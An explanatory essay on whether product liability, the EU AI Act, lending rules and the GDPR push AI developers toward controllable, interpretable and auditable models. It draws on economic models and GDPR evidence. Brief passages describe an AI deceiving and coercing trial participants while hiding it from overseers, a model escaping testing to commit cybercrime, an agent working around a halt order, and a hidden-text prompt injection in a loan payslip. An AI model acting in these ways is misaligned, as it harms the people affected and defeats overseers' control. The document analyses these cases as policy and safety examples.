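# Do liability and regulation create demand for controllable and auditable AI?

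## How legal duties could become demand for safer AI features

Product liability law makes companies pay for harm their products cause, while regulation sets requirements in advance. Both now affect AI. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk uses, American lenders have to explain credit refusals even when a machine-learning model produced them, and users and their families have sued chatbot developers.

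Besides compensating victims and generating paperwork, these laws may make companies willing to pay for AI that people can control, explain, record and check. If so, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) have a commercial reason to build those qualities into their models, whatever they think about safety.

### From a legal threat to a trained model

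The hypothesis is that when a law or lawsuit exposes a party to a cost, that party becomes willing to pay to avoid it, and a supplier responds to that demand. The supplier may change how the model is trained, or may only add a filter or paperwork.

A bank might use a frontier model to help decide personal loans. The model reads each application, including payslips and bank statements, and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer makes the final decision. The bank is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

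This bank is invented, but real banks are in nearly the same position. Customers Bank, a Pennsylvania lender with $26 billion in assets, has used OpenAI's products since 2023 and is working with the company to rework the bank's commercial lending, including underwriting, Banking Dive reported in April 2026. The AI's tasks include collecting documents and preparing credit memoranda, according to The Paypers' *Customers Bank signs multiyear AI partnership with OpenAI*. By October, the bank had closed some commercial loans in seven days in a pilot, compared with its usual 30 to 60, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026).

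Personal loans are a better example than business loans because the legal duties are clearer. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry association, notes that the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. In the United States, a lender that turns down a consumer must send an adverse action notice giving the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets the rules as requiring those reasons to match the real basis of the model's decision.

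So a bank that sends the wrong reasons has a legal problem caused by a model it did not build. McKenzie (2026), in the opinion piece *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, warns that banks are becoming accountable for decision systems they did not design and cannot see into, and urges them to ask their vendors hard questions. Such questions would pass legal pressure from the deployer to the developer, but banks may not ask them consistently. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), many banks that now use AI to rate borrowers and write up loan proposals have not changed their internal rules.

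Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turns the chain into a game between one model developer and several competing firms that rent its model. The developer chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the developer over the fee, decides how much extra safety training to do on its own data, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, through penalties or lost reputation. A firm's cost per unit of output is

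c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the developer's safety training and k is the firm's own. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much imperfect training costs the firm, so b rises when a regulator raises fines. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general data carries over to the firm's task.

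Each firm aims for a total level of safety training that rises with the fine, b, and does whatever part of it the developer has not done. If β is 1, doubling b raises that target by about 41%. As long as the firms do some of the training themselves, they also do all of the extra training, and the developer's own level does not depend on b. One more unit of safety from the developer only saves a firm the cost of producing that unit itself, so the firm will pay no more than that cost, however large the fine. With enough customers, the developer can spread one investment across all of them. It then does all the safety training, and a larger fine leads it to do more. Even so, Tsoy finds that the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry, since bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain.

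Tsoy's model supports the hypothesis less than it first seems to, because its firms can avoid accidents only through some kind of training, not by buying a filter or writing a policy. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Five properties a bank might pay for

Controllability is how reliably a system follows instructions and limits, and how readily people can correct or stop it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to whoever controls it, and to accept and carry out that controller's instructions. Suppose the bank tells the model to refer every loan above $40,000 to a person. A controllable model still does so on the ten-thousandth application, and it stops when an officer halts a batch halfway through.

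Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produced an output, including by examining its internal workings. *AI RMF 1.0*, from the American standards agency NIST, separates this "why" from transparency (what happened in the system) and explainability (how the system reached the decision). In the loan case, the bank needs to know whether a refusal was based on the applicant's debts or neighbourhood.

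Logging means keeping records of what a system received, did and produced. The bank would record the application file, the model version, the recommendation and the time. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such records miss many of the failures that matter, which come from unclear roles and weak human oversight. For example, the bank's log may show that the officer accepted the recommended refusal but not that the officer never opened the file.

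A robust system keeps working correctly under unusual, changed or hostile inputs. For example, an applicant might upload a payslip containing an instruction for the model to approve the loan, written in white text on a white background so that the officer can't see it. The instruction would not affect a robust system's recommendation.

An AI system is auditable to the extent that outsiders can check claims about it using records, tests and access to the system. For example, a bank supervisor might take 500 applications that a bank's AI system refused last year, change only the applicant's age, and rerun them to see whether the decisions change. The supervisor would need good logs and last year's version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

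Software around the model can do nearly all of the logging, but interpretability and robustness depend much more on the model itself.

### Four places to meet a duty

A company can meet a legal duty by changing the model, changing the product around it, buying software from someone else, or writing documents. The table shows all four options for two of the bank's problems.

| Where the duty is met | Giving true reasons for a refusal | Resisting hidden text in an upload |
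|---|---|---|
| Training-level change | The developer trains the model so that its stated reasons match what moved its recommendation | The developer trains the model on doctored documents until it ignores instructions inside them |
| Product-level control | The developer adds a setting that limits reasons to a list the bank has approved | The developer scans uploads before the model reads them |
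| Outside tool | The bank buys software that scores applicants and ranks the reasons, and the frontier model only puts them into words | The bank buys a filter from a security company |
| Documents alone | Bank policy makes the loan officer the decision-maker, and the officer picks the reasons | The staff manual tells officers to compare payslips with the originals |

Only the first row changes the frontier model. Some research supports the third row. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compared two tasks for a language model. In one, the model received a ranking of the factors behind a credit score, produced by an established attribution method, and had to preserve it. In the other, the model had to work out the ranking alone. The paper concludes that language models do best at putting auditable rankings into words, and should not replace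 the tools that produce them. This solves the bank's explanation problem by taking the scoring away from the frontier model, so it gives the developer no reason to make that model more interpretable.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out that language models write fluently whether or not the text is based on their input, so a baseless reason for refusing a loan can be more persuasive than the correct one.

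### Three tests for whether a duty reaches training

One test is whether the demand is large compared with the developer's other revenue. Developers have limited staff and computing power, so a feature that explains refusals competes with features that customers want for other reasons. The gains Customers Bank has announced are about speed. PYMNTS reported that the bank's parent company estimated more than $15 million a year in added capacity, and that the bank's staff reported saving 76,000 hours. These are the bank's own estimates, but they give a sense of the gains a compliance feature has to compete with, even at a mid-sized lender.

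Another test is whether the duty specifies a property of the model. The AI Act's logging rule (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". This requirement applies to the whole system, and a log export satisfies it. The American rule on refusals comes closer to specifying a property of the model, because the reasons given must be faithful to what the model did.

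Faithfulness turns out to be hard to pin down, though. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures of it:

- Sufficiency keeps only the factors named in the explanation and checks whether the model's score for its decision holds up.
- Comprehensiveness deletes those factors and checks whether the score falls.
- Infidelity gives every factor a weight, uses the weights to predict how the score will move when the inputs change, and takes the average squared error.

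They prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, the first two disagree when a model refuses anyone with missed payments or heavy debts and the applicant has both. "Missed payments" is a sufficient reason, since the model would refuse on that alone. But it fails on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse over the debts if the missed payments were deleted. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can justify some choices between measures, but other choices remained unresolved when they worked through a selection procedure that a US bank had proposed. A lender with that much discretion can look for a measure that its explanations already pass.

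The last test, probably the hardest of the three to pass, is whether something cheaper than training satisfies the duty. Retraining a frontier model is slow and affects every customer, while a filter or a policy can be in place within weeks. Tsoy's cap on what a firm will pay applies more strongly here than in the original game. If a supervisor accepts a policy document, the price of that document is roughly the most a bank will pay for a better-trained model on legal grounds.

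### Why the order of technologies matters

The hypothesis interests people outside compliance departments because of an older idea, differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom starts from the premise that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans are imperfect, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. His examples include getting vaccines and sensors ahead of biological weapons. Work that helps offence and defence equally is mostly neutral.

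Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) develop the idea in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, using climate policy, where low-emission technologies displaced riskier ones, as their precedent. They name defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes as worth advancing early. The approach only works if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They expect it to be used mostly by research funders, regulators and philanthropists.

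Commercial demand would add a much larger source of money than donations. If Bostrom is right that revenue makes a dangerous technology hard to stop, revenue from interpretability or robustness would make those hard to stop too, even if donations ended. A law that created paying customers for protective features could change the order in which protective and dangerous technologies arrive, without banning anything.

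Demand for these features may not make AI safer overall. A bank that can explain its refusals can also use AI for more of its lending, which brings the developer revenue for building more capable models. By Bostrom's standard, that is a gain only if protection advances faster than capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Buyers under legal pressure will tend to want what they can measure, such as complete logs. Some protective tools, such as software that finds vulnerabilities, also help attackers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

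A feature that a bank buys for compliance may do nothing to reduce severe risks. For example, a perfect record of a model's loan decisions doesn't affect whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Changes to the model's training are more likely to help, because the same model serves many other users, but their effect still depends on what the developer trained for.

Controllability is the property most likely to mislead here, because it can mean different things to the bank and to someone worried about severe risks. The bank wants a model that follows the bank's instructions. Someone worried about severe risks wants a system that the people responsible for it can safely stop, alter or retrain when the stakes are high, even if this conflicts with a customer's instructions. Suppose the bank tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of applications by Friday, and on Thursday the developer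 finds a dangerous fault and orders a halt. Training that rewards finishing the customer's task doesn't ensure that the agent will stop, and an agent that obeys its customer is also dangerous if the customer intends harm.

ISO/IEC's specification defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions, and it lists interrupted communication and limited resources among the causes. This definition fits a system that is unable to comply better than one that could carry out the halt but works around it. Ordinary loan work would seldom conflict with an instruction to halt, so the bank would learn very little from its own tests about how the model behaves in such a conflict.

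## What economic theory predicts about liability and safety research

Most economic work on liability starts from one small model, which the legal economist Steven Shavell develops in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. A firm does something that may injure people, and only the firm can prevent the accident. It chooses how much to spend on precautions, x, which economists call its level of care. More care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). If an accident happens, the firm pays damages L. The firm picks the x that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

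x + p(x)L

Each extra dollar of care reduces p a little, and usually by less than the dollar before it. The firm stops when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar in expected damages:

−p′(x)L = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the chance of an accident per extra dollar. The best level of care for society meets the same condition with total harm, H, in place of L. So if damages equal harm, the firm's cheapest choice is also the efficient one, and no regulator has to tell it which precautions to take.

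Suppose that the chance of an accident is p(x) = 1/(1 + x), where x is the firm's spending on care in millions of dollars, and that an accident does $100 million of harm. A firm that expects to pay for all of the harm spends $9 million on care, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident. A firm that expects to pay only $25 million spends $4 million, and the chance doubles to 20%.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it causes even if no one proves it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Suppose a firm would spend $9 million on safety under strict liability. If a court sets the negligence standard at $9 million, the firm spends the same amount, because meeting the standard frees it from damages. But it then pays nothing for harm from the remaining 10% risk, so it has less reason to cut back on the risky activity itself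 than it would under strict liability.

The result depends on strong assumptions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists them: firms are rational, fully informed and uninsured, markets have no other failures, and courts work as intended. In practice, liability (L) often falls short of harm (H). In the model in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005), victims recover too little because settlement bargaining is inefficient and laws may cap awards.

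### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

A firm can have a reason to prevent harm even without liability. Suppose it spends x per unit on safety, and a customer who values the product at v knows that it will cause them harm h with probability p(x). The customer will pay at most v − p(x)h, so the firm earns v − p(x)h − x per unit. It maximises that profit by taking the same level of care as it would under full liability.

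In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability may add little to firms' incentives to make products safe, because firms already lose sales when their products hurt customers and many products must meet safety regulations. Liability is also expensive. On average, it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses to move one dollar to a victim through the courts. They conclude that product liability is often unwarranted for widely sold products, though it may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak.

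The market argument assumes that customers know p(x). Daughety and Reinganum (2011), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, survey research on markets where producers know more than buyers. Trout summarizes this research as showing that the less buyers can observe about a product's safety, the further care tends to fall below the efficient level, and the more liability can raise it. Reputation can make up part of this shortfall, but it works less well when many firms sell similar products.

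Auditability can also have commercial value independent of the courts, because a firm with a safer product wants buyers to know about it. In *Product Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (1992) model a monopolist that does research by drawing successive safety levels from a fixed distribution, and then has to signal the result to buyers. According to Trout, more liability has mixed effects on welfare if a firm can prove its safety through disclosure or outside checks.

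The market argument does not cover harm to third parties (people who are not the maker's customers), because buyers do not pay less for a product that might injure strangers. One of Trout's AI examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

The lending bank from the earlier example falls between the two cases. It can measure how fast a model processes loans, but it can't easily see how often the model's stated reasons for a refusal are false. An applicant it wrongly refuses is the bank's customer but a third party to the developer. The developer bears the cost of a wrongful refusal only if the applicant can sue it directly, or if the bank passes the cost back through its contract or by changing supplier.

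### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. It plans as if L were the smaller of the harm and its assets. The firm above might spend only $4 million on care because it has only $25 million to lose.

Limited assets weaken liability's deterrent effect on a large AI developer only when the harm is catastrophic, but the effect is then large. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets and two ways to release a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release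 might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care and so isn't liable, which gives the developer a reason to choose it.

When a firm is near insolvency, part of the money it spends on care would otherwise go to its victims if a disaster occurred. This makes care cheaper for the firm, although the effect is small when disasters are rare. The firm's owners also stand to lose future profits as well as present assets. In a model by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout discusses, firms threatened mainly by lawsuits may take more care than is efficient, while those threatened mainly by weak profits take too little. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing a ruinous claim might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it.

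### Research that rivals can copy

In the basic model, a firm pays for care on every unit, as it would for a safety inspection. Most of the cost of research, however, comes up front, whatever the number of users. Suppose a new training method costs $90 million a year to develop and maintain, and saves a developer 25 cents per user per year in expected damages. A company with 400 million users saves $100 million a year, so it pays for the research. Four companies with 100 million users each save $25 million apiece, so none of them pays for it alone. Trout takes from Daughety and Reinganum's *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (2016) the general point that more competition reduces each firm's output, and therefore its return on upfront safety research. Tsoy's finding that a developer with enough customers does all the safety training has a similar cause.

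The four companies could share the cost, but each would prefer to let another pay and then copy the method. Economists call such benefits to rivals spillovers. Spillovers probably discourage training research more than filter development, because a filter company can charge every buyer, while rivals can read a published training method for free or hire the people who developed it.

Competition can also lead firms to spend more on safety, because when products are close substitutes, a firm can win customers from its rivals by being safer. It may even spend too much. But Trout notes that if faster or more capable models win more customers than safer ones do, a race for an early lead can draw money away from safety. In pollution control, one study found more investment in concentrated industries, but later work contradicted this finding.

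### What steers inventors

In the economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, inventors choose which of two technologies to improve by comparing the revenue each would bring, which is roughly price times units sold. High prices and large markets both attract research, but they often favor different technologies, since scarce things tend to be expensive and plentiful things tend to have large markets. When the technologies are close substitutes, research tends to go to the one with the larger market. Its lead can then grow, because each improvement brings in buyers, which attracts more research.

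Filters and safer training are partial substitutes. A law that gives companies a reason to buy filters might therefore lead to years of improvement in filters, making retraining look like worse value each year. Conversely, if buyers began paying more for models that were controllable without a filter, research on training could become self-sustaining.

The business scholar Michael Porter made a more optimistic argument about environmental rules in the 1990s. The weak version of the Porter hypothesis is that well-designed regulation leads firms to innovate more, and the strong version is that this innovation earns them more than compliance costs. Sceptics of the strong version ask why firms would need a law to make them do something profitable. Its defenders answer that managers overlook savings, and that firms hesitate to pay first for research that rivals will copy. A rule that binds every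 firm reduces the worry about rivals.

The argument that regulation creates demand for controllable AI needs only the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, which says that regulation prompts some innovation. But Porter favoured rules that set a goal and let firms choose the method, and a firm may choose the cheapest one that complies.

### A filter or a better model

Suppose a developer expects to lose $200 million a year from a certain kind of harm, counting damages, legal costs and lost customers. Changing how it trains the model would cost $150 million a year and remove 80% of the loss. Adding a filter would cost $20 million a year and remove 60%. Doing both would remove only 90%, because the two would prevent many of the same failures. These numbers are invented. The table gives the developer's total yearly cost, in millions of dollars, for three sizes of expected loss.

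| Expected loss with no safeguard | Do nothing | Filter only | Training change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 190 | 190 |
| 500 | 500 | 220 | 250 | 220 |
| 800 | 800 | 340 | 310 | 250 |

At an expected loss of $200 million, the developer buys only the filter. Adding the training change would cost $150 million and remove another 30% of the original expected loss, which is worthwhile only if that loss exceeds $500 million.

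If nobody sold filters, the developer would retrain the model at any expected loss above $187.5 million, so it would retrain at the example's $200 million. A cheap filter raises that threshold to $500 million. A lawsuit that doubled the expected loss from $200 million to $400 million would still not lead the developer to retrain.

If the true harm is $200 million, stopping at the filter is the best choice for society as well as for the developer. It becomes a mistake when the developer pays for only part of the harm. If the true harm is $600 million and the developer pays for a third of it, the developer still buys only the filter, even though using both safeguards would reduce the total cost to society from $260 million to $230 million.

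Revenue can change the developer's decision more easily than liability can. If the training change also made the model more useful and added $100 million a year in profit, a developer facing an expected loss of $200 million would do both, at a net cost of $90 million. An outside observer would then struggle to tell whether the law had caused the change.

### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

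In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that no developer could compensate the victims, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

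Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a hypothetical example of punitive damages based on the risk of a larger disaster. An AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

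The developer's expected payment equals the $2 billion risk only if a lawsuit like this one is certain. If one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion, and for rarer near misses the award itself could exceed what the developer can pay. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if developers expect few warning shots.

Weil also favors strict liability, partly because it would encourage safety research. Weil argues that negligence only requires a developer to adopt established safety practices, while a developer that must pay for every harm has a reason to invent better ones. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is broader than this. Courts can find a company negligent for releasing a product whose remaining risks are too large, as they have with drugs, so a developer can't escape liability just because nobody knows how to make its model safe.

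Current American law is an obstacle to the proposal. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts hesitate to award punitive damages that are many times the compensatory damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the argument, Weil says that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that never occurred, and that legislation is the more likely route.

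Another problem affects the choice between filters and training. In the discussion under that summary, Weil grants that developers might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A filter on the clinical-trial system's messages to patients might have prevented the lawsuit while leaving the system just as likely to deceive its overseers. Weil proposes tying punitive damages closely to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is reasonable, but a jury would have to judge the size of that reduction, which AI researchers find hard to measure.

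### Doubts about relying on lawsuits

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think that liability should supplement regulation and can't replace it. One reason is causation. Someone whose bank login a criminal steals with AI's help may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Ramakrishnan's later article offers a partial reply: courts have relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would shut out a whole class of deserving victims. When a company failed to give a warning, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded it. But this helps only victims who already know whom to sue.

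Courts are also slow. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle before a judgment that would clarify the law. Weil replies that legislatures could write the rules in advance, because companies respond to the liability they expect. This is sound, but a legislature would still have to pass such a law. Van der Merwe and colleagues themselves observe that the threat of long litigation can influence companies in the meantime.

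Liability works through the developer's own estimate of p(x), which may be wrong. The developers most eager to release a model may be the ones that most underestimate its dangers, a version of the winner's curse. Weil would require insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, has to agree before a release. Trout examines whether insurers can do this job.

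Strict liability might also discourage useful products, because developers would pay for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan finds this too blunt. If a developer had to pay for every misuse of its model's answers about safe doses of a medicine, it would train the model to refuse too often, however large its general subsidy. Liability would then affect training, but it would make the model less helpful.

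The main reason to doubt that liability encourages auditability is that a developer that investigates and documents its model's risks creates a record that plaintiffs can use against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, count them as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Ramakrishnan has since argued that strict liability would solve only part of the problem at most, because proof that a company knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages, and proof that its product caused the harm would be more damaging than under negligence. A legal duty to investigate looks like the better remedy, since without one, liability could reduce the demand for logs and tests.

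Weil concedes that lawsuits can't handle some harms at all, such as political disinformation.

### Predictions to test

If these models describe AI developers well, the evidence should show the following patterns.

1. Legal pressure first produces filters, age checks and other cheap controls. Developers retrain their models when large losses remain despite those controls. Expensive retraining after a minor claim, with a good filter available and no gain in sales, would count against this.
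2. Training-level changes come mainly from developers with many users, and are most common where the same change also makes the model more attractive to buyers.
3. Liability makes the most difference where customers can't see failures or where the victims are third parties. Where customers notice failures and can switch, developers fix them without much help from the courts.
4. Rules that require a property of the model itself lead to more research on training than rules that a log or a written policy can satisfy.
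5. The threat of lawsuits alone makes developers more reluctant to record what they know about risks. Duties to test and keep records counteract this.
6. Ordinary damages have little effect on spending to prevent disasters larger than a developer's assets. Evidence that developers had retrained models to reduce such risks because of compensation claims would contradict this.

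## What the GDPR changed inside technology companies

Several of these predictions can be checked against how real companies responded to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and has applied it since May 2018 to companies based in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. An American firm with only American customers had no new duties, so its behaviour gives some idea of what European firms would have done without the law.

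### What the law requires of engineers

Article 25 requires companies to build safeguards into a system from the start, which it calls data protection by design. Other articles require them to keep records of how they process personal data, assess the impact of risky processing before it begins and, in many cases, erase a person's data on request. *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems* (2019) counts 31 of the law's 99 articles as bearing directly on storage systems, whose designers normally aim for speed, low cost and reliability.

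The design duty in Article 25 is vague. It doesn't spell out specific measures and allows companies to take the cost of implementation into account, as *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) points out. Breaching it, or the duties on records and impact assessments, carries a maximum fine of 2% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €10 million, whichever is greater. The maximum for ignoring erasure requests is 4% or €20 million, again whichever is greater.

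Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines totaling more than €3 billion. A quarter of them were below €2,000. Meta received the largest, €1.2 billion, in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Two months later the European Commission approved a new legal framework for such transfers, so Meta could keep sending the data without rebuilding its storage.

The law also affects suppliers. *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems under GDPR* (2019) gives the example of Spotify, which collects its customers' listening histories and processes them on Google's cloud. The law bars Spotify from using a cloud provider that doesn't support its compliance, so Google must support it to make the sale. A frontier developer selling to a bank could face the same condition.

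### Companies kept less data

The best evidence of change inside companies comes from the records of a large cloud-computing provider. Demirer and colleagues used them to follow 37,304 firms, about half of them in the EU, from July 2015 to March 2020. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how EU firms changed after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 with how US firms in the same industry and with similar earlier cloud use changed. Two years later, EU firms stored about 26% less data and used about 15% less computing than the comparison predicted.

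These falls are relative to US firms. If US firms' storage had grown by 49% and EU firms' by 10%, the estimate would also be about 26%. The researchers could not see what kind of data firms stored, so they can't say how much of the difference was personal data. The results were similar for start-ups and for firms that used a single cloud provider, which makes it less likely that firms had moved their files elsewhere. But the study leaves out multinationals, the companies most like today's frontier developers.

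Demirer and colleagues infer from these choices that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by 28% for software firms. Larger firms had smaller increases. Because data are a small part of most firms' costs, total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software and 0.1% in manufacturing. A modest cost increase can therefore change a company's systems, at least when the company can reduce it by keeping less data.

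Most European firms seem to have waited to comply with the GDPR, despite two years' notice and very large maximum fines. Data storage at EU firms showed little sign of falling behind between the law's adoption and its application, and in a survey that Demirer and colleagues cite, only 10% of firms expected to comply before May 2018. This counts against Weil's view that companies respond to liability in advance.

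*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture funding in the EU and the United States. It found 17.6% fewer EU deals after the law took effect and 39.6% less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. The later journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, adds a comparison with the rest of the world and finds much smaller effects between 2016 and 2018. New ventures and those built on data lost the most. Funding is weak evidence of how companies designed their products, but fewer start-ups may mean fewer rivals for the large companies.

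### Fewer vendors and fewer apps

Most commercial websites load code from outside companies that sell advertising, measure audiences or host content. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked these vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which raised market concentration by 17%, according to an earlier version of the study (Johnson and Shriver, 2020, *Privacy & market concentration*).

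By the end of 2018 the overall fall had disappeared. Johnson and colleagues found that it lasted only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. A vendor's code is easy to remove and put back, so it makes sense that the effect faded where regulators looked less closely.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and finds that new app launches fell by half. It estimates that consumers' benefit from apps will be about a third lower in the long run. European apps also became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

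The causal claim is weaker here than in the cloud study because Google was also removing low-quality apps from the store in the same period. Only Google has the removal records needed to separate the effect of its clean-up from that of the law. Still, a company can also respond to a legal duty by withdrawing its product.

Some of the measured damage from the GDPR may be measurement error. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, cites a 12% fall in page views and online sales at websites that used Adobe's analytics software. That software records only the activity it is allowed to track, so visitors who refused tracking could disappear from the figures even if they shopped as before.

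### Banners, officers and form letters

The consent banner is the change most people noticed. The duty to ask before placing cookies comes from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, but the GDPR raised the standard for valid consent. In response, many website operators bought ready-made banners from consent-management companies.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 banners made with the five most popular of these tools on leading British websites. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: the visitor had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be pre-ticked. In an accompanying experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, so the non-compliant design was probably also more profitable.

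Regulators did get companies to change their cookie banners when they targeted a defect that was easy to measure. Around the end of 2021, France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million under the French cookie rules because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google introduced a "reject all" button in Europe the following spring.

Surveys that Demirer and colleagues gathered put the average cost of GDPR compliance at between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest companies. Labour made up between a fifth and a half of that cost, followed by technology, outside consultants and staff training. The International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated in 2019 that about 500,000 European organisations had registered a data protection officer. The surveys are rough, and some of their sponsors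 sell compliance services. They also don't separate technology spending on a company's own systems from spending on bought software.

For a bank using AI, the most relevant part of the GDPR is probably the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers of seven Swedish insurers ask how their premiums had been set. Together, the seven covered at least 90% of the home insurance market. Their replies included lists of factors, general descriptions and worked examples. An insurer can write any of these without making its pricing model more interpretable.

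The EU's Court of Justice made the duty stricter in 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the person assessed must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. But it suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result might satisfy the duty. A lender can learn this by rerunning the model with a higher income, without looking inside the model.

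### Deletion, noise and unlearning

Erasure led to some of the deepest engineering work. A large company may hold one customer's data in hundreds of databases, backups and logs. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon et al., 2020) describes a system that Facebook engineers helped build for this problem. Programmers label each type of data with what should happen to it when a user deletes something. The software then carries out the deletion in every database and flags missing labels. Across three social networks, it helped programmers correct thousands of old omissions that could have left data in storage after users deleted it.

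The GDPR gave Facebook a reason to do this, but so did its users and the American authorities, who fined it $5 billion in 2019 over privacy failures. The law's influence is easier to see in the trade-offs engineers faced. *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems* reports an attempt to make Redis, a popular database, comply strictly, which included logging every request as it happened. Redis then handled only about a twentieth as many operations. The paper concludes that compliance is a spectrum, and few companies would choose the strict end if it slowed their systems that much.

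Other privacy technologies are older than the law. Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that it reveals almost nothing about any one person. Formally, a method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most about 10%. Dwork and colleagues published the idea, called differential privacy, in 2006, and Google was using a version in its Chrome browser by 2014. Apple announced its own use in June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, too soon for the final text to have prompted the work.

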